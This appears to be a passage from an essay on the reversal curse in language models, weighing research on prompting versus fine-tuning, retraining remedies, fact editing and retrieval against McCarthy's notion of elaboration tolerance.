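GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance in its knowledge of real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked for the child of each of these parents, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, and GPT-4's training may have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals.

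The curse also affects the kind of fact that McCarthy cared about. If a model learns only from training that the pantry adjoins the kitchen, it may be unable to answer which room the kitchen adjoins. (Not every relation stays the same when the names change places. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test has to use the appropriate inverse, such as "wife" for "husband".)

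### The same facts by both routes

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in a long prompt or through fine-tuning, then had it choose between possible answers.

On the invented celebrities, the model was nearly perfect when the facts were in its prompt but scored close to zero after fine-tuning. Random guessing among the four names would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it chose names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the question was.

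The advantage of the prompt was smaller for reversals of nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". It was large for syllogisms, such as inferring from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did get some syllogisms right, perhaps because simple word associations happen to give the correct answer for certain forms.

A larger test used a made-up hierarchy of 110 categories with their properties. Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, possibly because related facts provided another way to reach the answer. Neither fine-tuning nor prompting worked well when the model knew only a category's parent and had to infer the rest. Putting the facts in the prompt usually works better than fine-tuning, but a smaller version of the model sometimes did worse with the prompt.

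Lampinen and colleagues then combined prompting with fine-tuning. They put the training facts in a model's prompt, had it generate rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added this text to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the model with the facts in its prompt, and in many cases better. So fine-tuning can store the consequences of a fact if a person or the model itself generates them first.

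These results matter for McCarthy's objection because the architecture is the same whether a fact is given in the prompt or learned through fine-tuning. A transformer that reverses a relation in its prompt can evidently represent it, so the failure after fine-tuning must come from how training stores the fact. McCarthy set aside how a system learns, but elaboration tolerance in a trained network depends on it.

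### Attempts to lift the curse

Several remedies change the training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A one-billion-parameter model trained with these sentences answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

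Another method hides words at random and trains the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that BERT, trained this way, reversed 86.4% of facts about invented celebrities. When the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to zero. The sentences about Alice fit this result, because they too train the model to produce her name.

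Even the successful models don't seem to store one fact that works in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart. In one type of model, a simple classifier could not tell whether a change in activations led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They concluded that the models probably store the two directions separately, although they did not rule out a more complicated link between them.

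Large models now often fail to recall facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it in its original context, and as known only if the model could answer two direct and two reversed questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without extended reasoning, couldn't recall 25–33% of them. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones except in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce. Across the models, extended reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but didn't know without it.

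### Editing a stored fact

Instead of training a model further, an engineer can try to calculate a change to the weights that replaces one stored fact with another. This is closer to McCarthy's brain surgery than to adding a sentence. The edited model may also miss what follows from the new fact. Berglund and colleagues report that Kevin Meng and colleagues developed such a method and found that it did not work in both directions. If an edit gives Tom a new mother, the model may name her when asked who Tom's mother is but fail to name Tom when asked who her son is.

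The simplest consequence of a relation is its reversal. If Tom had a new mother, he would also have new grandparents and perhaps new brothers and sisters. A logical database automatically applies its rules for these relations to the new fact, although someone still has to delete the old fact. A language model with the new fact in its prompt can at least try to work out the consequences when they are needed.

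### Is there still no salvage value?

Language models no longer have the problem McCarthy feared, that a network built for one task would have "no salvage value" when the task grew. The same weights can process a river puzzle, a riddle and a floor plan because all three are given as text. The room network had no input for anything beyond its 40 descriptors. Earlier training also helps with later tasks, as it did when RoBERTa learned to apply rules stated in English.

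*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that training on some facts in several forms can help a model retrieve new facts it has seen only as statements. The researchers trained two copies of a small model on invented countries and their capitals. One copy saw each fact only as a statement, "The capital of A is B", while the other also saw it in four other forms, including a question and a command. Both copies then learned new capitals from statements alone. When prompted with a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen in training, the first copy never gave the right answer, while the second did 97.7% of the time.

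The second copy had thus learned a way of answering that it could apply to facts it learned later. Accuracy on the list form was 90.0% after earlier training on currencies and 63.9% after earlier training on wrong capitals, so the earlier facts didn't need to be about capitals, or even to be true.

The first copy had also stored the new capitals, but the list form did not retrieve them. When Jang and colleagues gave it the list form but replaced its activations just before the answer with those from the ordinary statement, its accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. Even the second copy did poorly on wordings less like those it was trained on, and completed "X's capital is" correctly only 16.5% of the time.
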